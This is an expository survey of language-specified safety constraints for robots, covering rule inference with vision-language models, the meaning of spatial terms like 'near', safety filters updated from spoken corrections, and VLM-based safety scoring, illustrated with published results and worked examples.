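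In a separate test, GPT-4o filled in the form correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight. On a real robot, Feng and colleagues tried a single instruction, "Don't go under the standing desk", which is not vague. The robot obeyed it and reached its goal in a cluttered office.

### Rules inferred from the scene

A person who writes a rule in advance may not know what the robot will encounter. CORE, the camera-based system from Ravichandran and colleagues, therefore starts with only general guidance, such as following pedestrian social norms, and infers the specific rules itself.

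A VLM (Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters) lists the relevant objects and surfaces and applies four operators to them. ON refers to a surface, NEAR to a solid object, AROUND to an object and its surroundings, and BETWEEN to the area between several objects. The choice of operator depends on context. For example, a line of traffic cones closes off an area but scattered cones do not, so the VLM is prompted to consider how the cones are arranged.

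Ravichandran and colleagues ran 60 simulated trials. In half of them, the planner tried to do something unsafe, such as driving past a line of cones.

| Source of the rules | Success in unsafe trials | Success in safe trials |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rules supplied in advance | 97% | 100% |
| CORE, from camera images | 93% | 97% |
| Language model, before seeing the scene | 17% | 93% |
| None, collision avoidance only | 0% | 100% |

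The language model in the third row had the same instructions as CORE's VLM, so the difference comes from the VLM's ability to see the scene. The comparison covers only 12 tasks, each repeated five times, so it is weaker evidence of how CORE would handle unfamiliar hazards.

The VLM was less reliable on single images, where it identified unsafe regions correctly 85% of the time. A moving robot usually gets several chances to notice a hazard, but it can still miss it. In one run, the VLM listed a bin and a table, wrote that there were no hazards, and missed a wet-floor sign in plain view. When the VLM didn't write out its reasoning, accuracy fell from 85% to 77% for unsafe regions and from 91% to 61% for safe ones.

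CORE also has to decide how large "around" is, and it does so in pixels. It widens the object's outline with a 50-pixel kernel, which adds about 25 pixels on each side. The sideways width in metres is

width = pixels × distance / focal length,

with the focal length in pixels. The simulated camera has a focal length of 275, so 25 pixels cover 27 centimetres when the object is 3 metres away and 64 centimetres when it is 7 metres away. On the real robot's camera, with a focal length of 552, they cover 14 and 32 centimetres. CORE combines many views on one map, but the space it leaves around a person still depends partly on which camera the robot has and where it was when it saw them.

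### Selecting rules from a list

For tabletop tasks, *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* stores 93 written rules in a "Constraint Space" and selects the ones that apply. Searching only by how closely a rule's text resembles the task can return rules that don't apply. For example, a rule about spilling drinks resembles any task with a cup, even if the cup is empty.

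The system therefore trains two small networks to decide which rules apply. GPT-5.5 describes the scene in words, and an encoder turns the task and the description into an embedding. The first network uses this embedding to produce a direction w and an offset b, which define a boundary for that task and scene. The second turns each rule into a point x. A rule applies if w·x + b is positive, so the same rule can apply in one task and scene but not in another.

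After training on 50 scenes, the networks selected rules for 150 tasks in 50 new scenes.

| Method | Applicable rules found | Selected rules that applied | Exactly the right set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained networks | 37.5% | 40.2% | 2.7% |
| Text similarity | 24.3% | 26.1% | 0% |

The networks did better than text similarity but still missed five of every eight applicable rules. They also depend on GPT-5.5's description, which can omit a decisive fact, as Lou and colleagues' templates could.

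A second VLM, the Safety Inspector, checks each plan against the image before the robot acts. If it rejects the plan, it rewrites the set of applicable rules and the planner tries again. After three rejections, the robot calls for human help. Three fine-tuned versions of the inspector made the right pass-or-fail decision in 90% to 98% of 390 cases, although their complete corrections matched the expected answer in only 35% to 67%.

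Most of the system's benefit may come from the inspector. Ninety-three short rules would easily fit in the prompt of a current VLM, and the experiments did not test that simpler approach. The system can retrain itself on the inspector's corrections, but the evidence that this helps is weak. Over five successive batches of ten scenes, people judged 30%, 40%, 20%, 20% and 50% of the final plans safe and complete.

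In two demonstrations on a real robot arm, the system moved a bottle out of the way before picking up a ball, and put away a pair of scissors before moving a roll of tape. Both precautions are reasonable, but the second required the robot to pick up a sharp object the user never mentioned.

### How much space "near" takes up

Once a rule applies, its threshold can decide whether the task is possible. Suppose a laptop measuring 36 by 24 centimetres lies in the middle of a table measuring 160 by 80, with its long side parallel to the table's. The robot must not bring a cup "near" it. If r is the threshold, the forbidden area is the laptop plus a border of width r with rounded corners:

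area = 36 × 24 + 2r(36 + 24) + πr².

At 10 centimetres, this is 2,378 of the table's 12,800 square centimetres. At larger thresholds, part of the border extends past the table's edge and doesn't count. The calculation treats the cup as a point.

| "Near" means within | Table area left for the cup | Gap on each side of the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 81% | 18 cm |
| 30 cm | 45% | none |
| 50 cm | 17% | none |

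The laptop is 28 centimetres from each long edge of the table. With any threshold above that, a hard constraint would make it impossible for the robot to carry the cup over the table from one end to the other, and the word "near" doesn't indicate whether the user would accept that.

### Whether people agree

People can agree closely on what counts as near in a particular scene without using a fixed distance. Hund and Plumert (2007), in *What Counts as By?*, placed small blocks around a box and asked whether each one was "by the box". Adults said yes to blocks 30.5 centimetres away 91% of the time when no other blocks were closer, but only 6% of the time when some were. For blocks 15.2 centimetres away, the figures were 98% and 7%.

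In *Context Affects Scale Selection for Proximity Terms*, Burigo and Coventry found that a third object changes how well "near" and "far" describe the same distance. A robot's user could therefore mean something different by "near the laptop" after the clutter around the laptop is cleared.

The distance that counts as "near" also depends on the scale of the scene. Zariņa, Šķilters and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Scale on the Perception of Proximity as Represented in Latvian*, asked 25 adults to rate descriptions of photographs from 1 to 5. The Latvian word for "near" scored just over 4 both for small objects 20 to 25 centimetres apart and for large scenes with distances of 5 to 6 metres. For objects less than 2 centimetres apart it scored only about 2.4, presumably because "next to" fits better. If a robot learned "near" from such descriptions, a rule against putting a cup near the laptop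 might not stop it from placing the cup so that it touches the laptop.

People agree less when they have several words to choose from. *IDEALI* (2022), a system for locating connected devices, sets "very close" at 0.3 metres, "near" at 0.6 and "in the vicinity" at 1.2. Of 60 responses to one situation, 27 were "in the vicinity", 10 were "near" and 23 were blank.

Participants in these studies described scenes rather than judging what was safe, and the thresholds for the two may differ. Direct evidence about safety is scarcer and mostly concerns distance from people. In *CALM* (2026), 41 seated participants stopped a humanoid robot as it approached. *CALM* warns against treating these distances as fixed thresholds for everyone, and they were also affected by how long the robot took to stop. *SensHRPS* (2025) notes that preferred distances vary with a robot's size, direction of movement and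 social role.

Researchers also use different distance limits for robots near people. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) sets the limit for "unsafe" at 0.6 metres from a pedestrian in one dataset and 0.5 metres in another. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) requires a robot to slow to 30% of its maximum speed within 1 metre of a person and to stop within 0.5 metres.

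### Who should set the number

A language model can judge which objects need more caution, but it may not use that judgment when it writes a program. In *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation*, Bae, Han and colleagues (2026) built 625 simulated kitchen tasks in which a robot passes an obstacle that is living (such as a baby), fragile (a vase) or robust (a bin). Their score is 1 if the robot is always most cautious around living things and least cautious around robust ones, about 0 if the obstacle type makes no difference, and −1 if the order is reversed.

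| How the model Qwen3.5-9B set clearance and speed | Score for the numbers | Score for the robot's motion |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a separate question | 0.98 | not tested |
| Writing a VoxPoser program | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Clearance first, then speed, then the program | 0.93 | 0.58 |

When the model wrote the whole program at once, it set clearances averaging 47 centimetres for living things, 34 for robust objects and only 12 for fragile ones, because it often set none for them. It also copied a 30-centimetre slow zone from an example in its prompt. It usually attached this zone to the wrong object and otherwise made it smaller than the clearance, so the robot never entered a slow zone around the obstacle in any task.

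Asking for the numbers separately fixed much of this but sometimes made the robot too cautious. The three-step method failed 22 times, each time near a living obstacle and when the model had specified 20% of normal speed or less. The robot stalled beside the obstacle and in five cases touched it. Bae and colleagues suggest setting a minimum speed.

A VLA has no separate number to check. Adding "Be very careful" to an instruction that already named the obstacle changed one VLA's score from −0.04 to 0.03, and the share of tasks it completed without a collision fell from 38% to 36%.

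A cautious default can come from physics. *AnyUser* (2026), a system for household robots, starts from the stopping distance:

distance = v² / (2 × braking deceleration) + v × delay + sensor error.

At 0.3 metres per second, with braking at 0.6 metres per second squared, a delay of 0.1 seconds and a sensor error of 0.1 metres, this gives 0.075 + 0.03 + 0.10 metres, or about 21 centimetres. The paper gives about 25 and rounds up to 30. At twice the speed, the distance would be 46 centimetres. This is a sound minimum for avoiding a collision, but it doesn't account for how far water splashes or how close a robot can come before it frightens someone. A fixed default of 30 centimetres would also block both ways past the laptop in the table example.

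The user knows best what the rule is for. Few nurses could specify a turning limit in radians per second, but most could look at a shaded zone on a screen and say whether it is too big. It is probably best to let the stopping distance set the minimum, have the model propose a value above it in a separate query, and show the result to the user. This leaves open when the robot should wait for an answer before moving. The system should also store the number with the sentence, so that a user can change 30 centimetres to 20 without rewording the rule.

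## Learning constraints from spoken corrections

People often notice a bad threshold only when the robot is already moving, and then they object aloud. A correction such as "Not so close to the laptop" resembles a rule written in advance, but the robot keeps moving while the person speaks. The correction's meaning depends on the scene, including what the robot was doing at that moment. It also doesn't specify whether it applies only to this movement or to every later one too.

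### Adding a region while the robot drives

In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024), a user warns a wheeled robot about a coffee spill or an area behind caution tape. The robot's map of walls and furniture doesn't show these hazards, because a spill has almost the same shape as bare floor.

An open-vocabulary detector, a vision model that searches an image for whatever a text describes, receives the camera image and all the user's commands so far. It draws boxes around the matching areas, and depth readings place the boxes on the floor plan. The system then enlarges the failure set, the set of states that the robot must never enter:

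new failure set = old failure set ∪ new region.

The safety filter relies on the worst-case value V, so V has to change too. Computing V from scratch means setting it to the present margin everywhere and repeating the recursion until the values settle. Santos and colleagues instead start from the previous V. A spill changes V only at states from which the robot might be unable to avoid it, so most of the old values are already correct and the computation finishes sooner. In their timing study, an update took 3 seconds.

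They tested the method in two simulated homes, one with an exercise area and one with an expensive rug, and on a real robot with caution tape. Only the language-informed filter kept the robot out of the forbidden region and away from ordinary obstacles in all three settings. A planner that received the same regions but had no filter failed in all three, twice by hitting an obstacle. The filter intervened for 24% of the run in the exercise room, 62% in the hallway with the rug and 29% on the real robot. The real robot took 26 seconds to reach its goal instead of 18. Each setting has a single pass-or-fail result, not a rate over many runs.

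The wording affected how much of the floor the robot had to avoid. "Floormat and weights" produced a region 0.83 times the true size, while "exercise station" produced one 4.04 times the true size, which covered most of the room.

### Between the remark and the update

The detector and the computation of V run in parallel with the robot's control. Until they finish, the robot moves under the old filter, which treats the spill as ordinary floor. The simulated robot has a top speed of 1 metre per second, so it can travel 3 metres during a 3-second update, plus the distance it covers while the person is speaking.

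Santos and colleagues gave the command 6, 9 or 12 seconds into a simulated run. The filter kept the robot out of the exercise area in the first two cases, but the 12-second command came too late, and the filter could only steer the robot back out as fast as possible. The simulated robot had a minimum speed of 0.1 metres per second, so it could not stop and wait for the update. The real robot could stop, but its user gave the caution-tape command at the start of the run, so the hardware result shows that the robot can obey a new rule but does not test its response to a late correction.

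Later systems avoid recomputing V. Feng and colleagues' sampling filter applies a new rule once the language and vision models have processed it. Changing the rule in Tabbara and colleagues' text-conditioned filter means changing the text, but in tests on pick-and-place, table-wiping and block-stacking, the filter transferred only partially to constraints it had not been trained on. A simpler precaution is to slow the robot as soon as someone starts speaking, although an arm holding a full cup has to slow gently.

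### Costs, notes and training data

An earlier system stored corrections as costs in the robot's planner. In *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback*, Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2022) trained a network to turn an image and a sentence into a map of costs over positions, a second map for speed, and a mask. The planner adds the masked cost to its existing ones. The mask also determines how long the correction lasts. If it covers the whole map, as for "stay away from the bottle", the system keeps the cost permanently. If it marks a path, as for "go to the left of the bottle", the system suspends the original goal until the robot reaches the new point, then restores it.

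The planner failed on 6.4% of simulated problems, usually because it got stuck behind an object. One correction solved 81% of these failures, and two solved 93%. "Stay away" commands succeeded 95% of the time, but the cost function used to train them decreases with distance from the object's centre and doesn't define how far is far enough.

*Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, 2023) presents DROC, a system that stores corrections as notes. GPT-4 decides whether a correction concerns the plan ("open the drawer first") or a skill ("a bit to the right"), and afterwards summarises what might be useful again, such as a grasp position or "the user wants stationery in the white drawer". For a new task, DROC retrieves notes by the similarity of the task descriptions and of the objects' appearance. On new tasks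 that depended on user preferences, people had to give 0.5 corrections on average, compared with 1 when the system only reused old plans. Three of the authors acted as the users.

*Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu et al., 2024) trains the policy itself on spoken corrections. A high-level policy issues short instructions to a low-level policy that moves two arms. A person's words temporarily replace those instructions, and the system later fine-tunes the high-level policy on them. It also saves data from the 2 seconds before each interruption, because people take time to react. Spoken help raised success rates by 15 to 50 percentage points across the stages of three tasks, including packing a bag. After fine-tuning, the robot kept most of this improvement without help. The corrections mainly concerned doing the task well, and nothing in the method prevents the policy from repeating a forbidden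 action.

### One remark, four readings

Suppose an arm carries a cup past a laptop, and its planner chooses the clearance d, in centimetres, that minimises

k × d + w / d,

where k is the cost of each extra centimetre of detour and w is the weight on closeness. The best clearance is √(w/k). With k = 1 and w = 225, the cup passes at 15 centimetres, and the user says "not so close to the laptop".

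The robot could move away this once and store nothing from the correction. It could adopt a hard minimum distance, such as 30 centimetres, or raise w to 900, which gives the same distance on this route. It could also store a preference, such as "keep drinks away from electronics". All four can satisfy the user now, but they lead to different behaviour on the next task.

| Reading | Cup passes the laptop on a crowded table (k = 4) | Fetch a charger 12 cm from the laptop | Put a glass down beside a tablet |
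|---|---|---|---|
| This movement only | Passes at 7.5 cm | Allowed | Allowed |
| Minimum distance of 30 cm | Stays 30 cm away or stops | Impossible | Allowed |
| Higher weight | Passes at 15 cm | Allowed, at a higher cost | Allowed |
| Preference about drinks and electronics | Looks for a wider route, with no set distance | Allowed | Looks for another place |

With the higher weight, the robot keeps the same clearance that the user complained about. The hard minimum prevents that but also blocks a harmless errand. Only the stored preference protects the tablet, but a filter can't enforce it until it is expressed as a number.

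### How far a correction should reach

*CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "reach" for the situations a correction applies to. In the paper's example, a robot puts a glass beside a laptop, near the table's edge, and the person says, "Not there." The person might want drinks kept away from the laptop or away from the edge. If someone then moves the laptop to the middle of the table, the original spot is fine under the first rule but still wrong under the second.

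CRAFT reuses an earlier verdict when the scene is nearly identical. Otherwise it combines its memory of past verdicts with about 1,800 candidate rules and a simple learned classifier, giving more weight to whichever has best predicted past feedback. After each verdict, it multiplies a candidate rule's weight by 0.95 if the rule predicted the verdict and by 0.05 if it did not. "Not there" fits both a rule about the spot and a rule about the laptop, so their relative odds don't change. If the laptop then moves and the person accepts the robot using the old spot, the odds become 19 to 1 in favour of the laptop rule.

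Trying the spot is a poor way to learn a safety rule, though. CRAFT scores an acceptable action as +1, a wrong one as −1 and doing nothing as 0, so acting has a higher expected score than doing nothing whenever the chance of being right exceeds 50%. If ruining a laptop scored −20, that chance would have to exceed 95%. Zhang and colleagues make no claim about safety, and their one study of unequal harms failed its validity check. In robot simulations with simulated feedback, CRAFT asked fewer questions than language-model agents with persistent memory, but some of those agents made fewer mistakes and adapted better when the requirements changed.

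*CRAFT* deals with yes-or-no verdicts, but when the person also gives a reason, a language model can use it to widen the rule. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, which edits the list of features that a robot's reward depends on. After the correction "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX adds distance to the laptop as a feature, generalises it to all electronics, and removes features that now seem irrelevant. It then learns from demonstrations how much each feature matters. In a simple grid world, a comparison system that could only add features scored a perfect 1.00 when the correction called for an addition, but 0.59 when it called for a generalisation.

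Generalising works for the tablet in the table above, but it could also stop the robot from putting a drink near a kitchen timer. Removing features is riskier, because the robot loses an earlier precaution if the language model removes a feature about hot pans as irrelevant to a remark about a laptop.

A demonstration can also narrow what a spoken correction could mean. In *OopsieRecover* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026), a person takes control of the arm, shows a better movement and describes the problem. A VLM then writes a cost function with a gate, which limits when the cost applies (for example, only while the robot is placing a mug). The frozen VLA proposes several movements, and the system picks the one with the lowest predicted cost.

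The system sets the threshold to the lowest cost recorded while the gate was open during a fixed window before the person took over. It then intervenes whenever the cost exceeds that threshold. Suppose a cup approaches a laptop at 10 centimetres per second and the person takes over at 8 centimetres. With a 1-second window, the robot will start correcting itself at about 18 centimetres, and with a 2-second window at about 28. The window allows for the person's reaction time, but its length partly determines what distance counts as "close".

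With eight corrections, the method reached 84% success on a simulated coffee-mug task, while fine-tuning the VLA on at least eight corrections reached 28%. In a separate test, a single correction about a steam handle prevented the same collision in all ten new scenes. The cost functions use only positions and shapes, so they cannot distinguish a full cup from an empty one unless their geometry differs.

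People can also show what they mean by moving an object. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), a person rearranges the scene while the robot's motion stays the same. Sliding the laptop away changes only its distance from the glass, whereas moving the glass also changes the glass's distance from the table's edge.

### Misheard words and mistaken objects

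Much of the evidence on spoken corrections comes from text. Santos and colleagues filled in written templates such as "Avoid the X", Sharma and colleagues' network takes a text string, and neither they nor Zha and colleagues describe a speech recogniser. Shi and colleagues used a microphone. Their users said "stop" before giving a correction, so the robot had to recognise only one short word while it was moving. The success rates include any effect of mishearing but do not measure it separately.

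A speech recognition error can be more harmful in a constraint than in an ordinary command. If the robot hears "avoid the mug" instead of "avoid the rug", the detector may find a mug and forbid the wrong area. If there is no mug, the detector may find nothing, and the robot drives over the rug while the user thinks it has understood. Repeating the rule back before saving it would catch many of these errors, but the robot should already be moving slowly when it does so.

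A robot can choose the wrong object even when the spoken correction is accurate. When a scene contained two objects of the same type, Sharma and colleagues' network drew paths to both. On a real arm, it handled 17 of 20 new phrasings but only 4 of 10 references to unfamiliar objects. Shi and colleagues' system cannot interpret pointing, so a user would have to describe the object instead of saying "not that one". Directions are also ambiguous. Zha and colleagues found that people usually mean them relative to the object, so "forward" at a drawer means towards the drawer.

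### Seeing and undoing what the robot learned

Santos and colleagues' update only adds regions, so the floor where a spill was remains forbidden after someone wipes it up. Deleting the region is easy, but the old V is a worse starting point for a deletion than for an addition. Removing a hazard should raise V, and a recursion that starts from the old, lower values can settle below the correct ones. The robot would then avoid safe places, so it is better to recompute V from scratch.

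DROC's notes are easier to inspect than the corrections in *Yell At Your Robot* because many are plain sentences, but some go out of date. For example, the note that the white shelf is full becomes false when someone takes a book. *Yell At Your Robot* trains corrections into the network's weights, where nobody can read them. To remove one reliably, an engineer would have to delete the recording and train again from the earlier policy.

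In *Trajectory Adaptation Using Large Language Models*, Maurya, Ghosh and Prakash (2025) use GPT-4o to write a plan in plain language along with code that changes the robot's path. The code runs only after the user approves the plan. They tested this in simulation with text commands. The user sees the plan rather than the code, so an error that appears only in the code can still get through.

Changing a stored preference does not guarantee that the robot will follow the new one. *CarryOn* (2026) describes a robot assistant that keeps preferences across conversations and lets users revise them. In a sandwich-making test on a real robot, it followed the revised preferences in 20 of 24 subtasks. Even one mistake could be dangerous if the revised preference concerned an allergy.

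## Vision-language models that score each step

A map or a generated program has to locate the cup and the laptop before it can compute a cost. A VLM can judge the camera image directly, which suits rules with no obvious formula, such as keeping a stack of plates stable. Most VLMs used this way are too slow to run at every control step, so researchers mainly use them to label training images.

### Kinds of judge

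| Judge | Input | Output | Use and speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption similarity | One image and two fixed lists of captions | A similarity score for each list | Every step or every fourth step of training, 7 to 9 milliseconds per image |
| Yes/no question | One image and the rule | "Failure" or "not failure" | Once per saved frame, probably about as slow as a rubric |
| Choice between frames | Two images and the rule | Which image is safer | Once per pair of saved frames, probably no faster |
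| Rubric | One image and several questions | One score per question | Once per saved frame, about half a second on one GPU |

Tetteh and Fleming used CLIP, which took 7 to 9 milliseconds to score a step. Tayal and Nambi scored 25,600 frames on eight GPUs in about 26 minutes, or about half a second per frame on each GPU. An arm that receives 20 commands per second has 50 milliseconds for each, so only caption similarity, the method used with CLIP, could run fast enough. CLIP still slows training. In a racing simulator, it added 6.5% to the training time when called every fourth step and about 20% when called every step. In an environment that otherwise needs no rendered images, training took about 4.5 times as long.

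Tabbara and colleagues tested the yes/no question on a simulated arm. Each image combines an outside view with the view from the wrist camera, and the prompt includes a rule such as "avoid the wine bottle". Touching, moving or toppling the bottle counts as a failure, even if the robot does so by pushing another object into it. The VLM returns a label, a short explanation and a confidence from 1 to 5.

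An image without a failure counts as safer than one with a failure. If neither image shows a failure, the safer one has more space between the arm and the bottle. If both do, an image of the arm touching the bottle counts as safer than one where the bottle has fallen over. These comparisons can train a network to rank images, but they don't set the zero point of its scores. "The first image is safer" could mean that the gripper is 10 centimetres from the bottle instead of 5, or that the bottle is still upright instead of lying on its side.

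A judge can also give one overall score. In *VLM-SAFE*, Qu, Huang and colleagues (2025) give a VLM a car's front camera image and speed, and ask it for a score between 0 (critical) and 1 (ideal). Descriptions define points on the scale, such as 1.0 for an empty road, 0.5 for a pedestrian near the kerb and 0.2 for a cyclist in the car's lane. The VLM scores a saved driving dataset once and is not needed for the rest of training or for running the finished driving policy.

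### Similarity to "safe" and "danger" captions

In the simplest form of caption similarity, which *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) sets out, the reward is the cosine similarity between the embedding of the image and that of a caption describing the goal. Tetteh and Fleming instead use four safe captions and four danger captions per environment. One of the danger captions is "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". For each list they compute

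u = average over the captions of cos(image embedding, caption embedding),

score = (u + 1) / 2.

In an invented example, each list has two captions, and the image's cosines are 0.27 and 0.25 with the safe captions and 0.24 and 0.22 with the danger captions. Then u_safe is 0.26 and the safe score is 0.63, while u_danger is 0.23 and the danger score is 0.615. The scores are close because CLIP's cosines vary little. In the racing simulator, the danger score averaged 0.624, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.25.

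The safe score adds a bonus to the reward, while the danger score enters the update of the Lagrange multiplier. The bonus is 0.1 × κ × (safe score), where

κ = |2σ(100(u_safe − u_danger)) − 1|

and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In the example κ is 0.91 and the bonus is 0.057. If the two averages swap, so that the image looks more like the danger captions, κ is still 0.91 because of the absolute value, and the bonus is 0.056. The agent therefore earns almost as much for a frame that looks dangerous as for one that looks safe.

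*VLM-RL* (2024) uses the difference between the two similarities, which changes sign when they swap. It still fails in some cases, including one where a car left the road and the similarity to the danger caption fell. Tetteh and Fleming found that none of their CLIP scores rose before collisions in the racing simulator. The audit *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (2026) concludes that a score of this type measures its captions instead of the hazard.

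### Five questions and a calibrated margin

In ShieldVLA, Tayal and Nambi's fine-tuning method, the VLM rates safety using a rubric that has a separate question for each factor, such as distance or visibility, and describes several points on each scale. They argue that a single safety rating from 1 to 10 mixes unrelated factors and that the VLM's scale drifts from one image to the next.

The table shows the five questions for a small wheeled robot, slightly reworded, with invented scores for one frame.

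| Question | Weight | Invented score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close is the nearest obstacle? | 5 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Is the robot heading towards it? | 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Is the robot touching it, or about to? | 5 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| How much of the obstacle is out of view? | 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| How little room is there to get around it? | 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Total | 19 | | 6.6 |

Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight VLM with eight billion parameters, answers each question with a score from 0 (safe) to 1 (dangerous). For the first question, 0.3 means the obstacle looks small, 0.6 that it fills a noticeable part of the image, and 1.0 that it dominates the image. Tayal and Nambi set each question's weight by hand, and the weighted sum of the scores, ρ, ranges from 0 to 19.

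The sum doesn't show where safe ends and unsafe begins. To find that boundary, Tayal and Nambi use one label per episode, which records whether anything unsafe happened. They copy this label to every frame of the episode and fit a logistic regression with two parameters, a and b, giving safe and unsafe frames equal total weight:

P(unsafe) = σ(aρ + b),

h = −(aρ + b).

With invented values of a = 0.5 and b = −4, the frame in the table has a margin of h = −(3.3 − 4) = 0.7 and a 33% probability of being unsafe. A frame with ρ = 11.3 would have a margin of −1.65 and a probability of 84%. The boundary lies at ρ = 8. The margin is in log-odds, so 0.7 doesn't correspond to any particular distance.

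This calibration can correct a reversed scale. In the prompt for a simulated car seen from above, a score of 0 means that an obstacle fills the frame and 1 means that no obstacle is visible. The regression can correct for this with a negative value of a. But it can't fully correct a misleading prompt. The prompt for a household robot begins with the statement that the simulator has detected a collision or safety violation, yet the VLM also scores frames in which nothing has gone wrong. If the false statement raises every score equally, b can absorb the change. If it makes the VLM worse at distinguishing safe frames from unsafe ones, no choice of a and b can restore the lost distinction.

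### One label for a whole episode

When a robot crosses an empty room and hits a chair at the end, copying the episode's label to every frame marks the frames from the empty room as unsafe too. The boundary between safe and unsafe then lies where a frame is equally likely to come from a safe or an unsafe episode, which may be far from where the danger begins.

Suppose 80% of frames in unsafe episodes look harmless, compared with 95% in safe ones. If the two classes have equal weight, a harmless-looking frame has a 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.95) = 46% chance of being labeled unsafe, and a risky-looking frame has a 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 80% chance. Even a perfect fit would give these frames margins of 0.17 and −1.39, respectively, so a frame showing an empty room would count as only just safe.

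If the unsafe episodes were longer and 87% of their frames looked harmless, the margin for those frames would fall to 0.09. This is below ShieldVLA's threshold of 0.1 for treating the wheeled robot as safe, so the robot would appear to be in danger everywhere. Labels that also recorded when the violation happened would avoid much of this problem, and a person watching the episode could probably note the time with little extra effort.

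### New questions from misranked frames

Calibration can shift or stretch the scores, but it can't change how they rank the frames except by reversing the order. Tayal and Nambi therefore look for pairs in which a frame labelled unsafe has a higher margin than one labelled safe. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, receives both frames and the current questions, and writes a new question that would separate the two frames. They add the most frequently proposed questions to the rubric.

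For the wheeled robot, 17 of 30 pairs led to a question, weighted 4, about how close the robot is to the obstacle's edge. The other 13 led to a question, weighted 5, about how far the obstacle overlaps the robot's footprint. For the household robot, the main proposals from 40 pairs were about a blocked path and the distance to the nearest obstacle.

In a test on 160 positions of the wheeled robot, adding the two new questions raised the share of unsafe-safe pairs that the scores ranked correctly from 51% to 61%. Guessing would give 50%. The new questions largely repeat the old ones about closeness and contact. Questions on these two subjects now account for 19 of the 28 points, up from 10 of 19, so some of the improvement may come from their heavier weighting.

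The copied labels also create false disagreements. An early frame from an episode that later ended in a crash may be safer than a frame showing a near miss in a successful episode. The scores would then be right, but the larger model would still be asked to write a question that reverses them.

### Switching between reward and recovery

The method uses the margins to train a critic, a network that estimates the worst margin still to come after a given action. If the critic's value for the policy's action is above a threshold, the training update optimizes only task reward. Otherwise, it changes the action only to raise the critic's value, which teaches the policy to recover. A Lagrange multiplier, by contrast, applies the same penalty weight in every state.

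The published algorithm queries the VLM at every training step. At half a second per frame, the queries for the wheeled robot's 12 million steps would take more than 1,600 GPU-hours, but Tayal and Nambi report 64 for the training run. Most steps must therefore have used margins obtained without a new query, perhaps from stored scores.

### Results in five environments

Tayal and Nambi tested ShieldVLA on a simulated car (Dubins-VL), a small wheeled robot (TurtleBot-Nav), a household robot that either travels to a place or fetches an object (Safety-CHORES Nav and Fetch), and an arm reaching past a cylinder (Franka-Reach). SafeVLA uses a Lagrange multiplier, and VisionCBF uses a barrier condition learned from images. Each cell gives the success rate and the average cost per episode over 200 episodes. A run succeeds only if the robot reaches its goal without any violations.

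| Environment | No safety method | SafeVLA | VisionCBF | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins-VL | 8% / 45.7 | 22% / 2.66 | 18% / 1.31 | 32% / 1.30 |
| TurtleBot-Nav | 30% / 22.2 | 34% / 14.6 | 38% / 12.1 | 54% / 6.90 |
| Safety-CHORES Nav | 45% / 13.2 | 59% / 1.82 | 24% / 1.22 | 68% / 1.44 |
| Safety-CHORES Fetch | 15% / 14.1 | 34% / 8.98 | 18% / 6.34 | 49% / 5.50 |
| Franka-Reach | 10% / 45.0 | 34% / 13.4 | 29% / 6.8 | 45% / 3.50 |

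ShieldVLA had the highest success rate in all five environments and the lowest cost in four. On Safety-CHORES Nav, VisionCBF had a slightly lower cost but succeeded far less often. Tayal and Nambi report that, compared with SafeVLA, ShieldVLA reduced cost by 57% on average and raised success by 13 percentage points. The table supports the success figure, but its five cost reductions average about 47%.

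ShieldVLA's remaining costs are not negligible. On TurtleBot-Nav, the obstacle is a virtual cylinder that the robot can drive through, and the cost is the number of time steps it spends inside. ShieldVLA's cost of 6.90 corresponds to about 0.7 seconds inside the cylinder per episode. When Tayal and Nambi changed the colours and lighting, the cost rose to 10.7, still less than half of SafeVLA's 22.7.

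On Dubins-VL, a version of the method trained on exact distances reached 38% success with a cost of 1.13. The judge's labels therefore came fairly close to exact ones in this environment, which is the simplest and the only one where this comparison was made.

### Rubric scores against a collision signal

To test how much the rubric helped, Tayal and Nambi replaced its margin with a collision signal from the simulator, which was +1 when the robot was safe and −5 when it collided. They kept the critic and the switching rule the same.

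| Environment | Collision signal: success / cost | Rubric: success / cost |
|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot-Nav | 31% / 2.80 | 54% / 6.90 |
| Safety-CHORES Nav | 65% / 1.60 | 68% / 1.44 |
| Safety-CHORES Fetch | 60% / 7.14 | 49% / 5.50 |
| Franka-Reach | 25% / 1.20 | 45% / 3.50 |

The rubric raised success in three of the four environments. The gains were clear on TurtleBot-Nav and Franka-Reach, although the collision signal gave much lower costs there. On Safety-CHORES Nav, the gain was only 3 percentage points, about the same as the variation between training runs. On Safety-CHORES Fetch, the rubric gave lower cost but also lower success.

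Dense labels therefore did not make the robots safer overall. In two environments, their main benefit was letting the robot work closer to obstacles and finish more tasks. Tayal and Nambi explain that the collision signal has no gradient away from the collision, so the critic switches to recovery too early and keeps the policy out of safe areas.

A different threshold might have fixed some of that. On Dubins-VL, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.15 cut the cost from 4.24 to 0.08, while success fell only from 42% to 41%. The comparison used the same threshold for both signals even though their scales differ, so it doesn't show how well the collision signal would do with a threshold chosen for it. One practical advantage of the rubric is that it needs only one safety label per episode, whereas the collision signal needs an exact label at every step.

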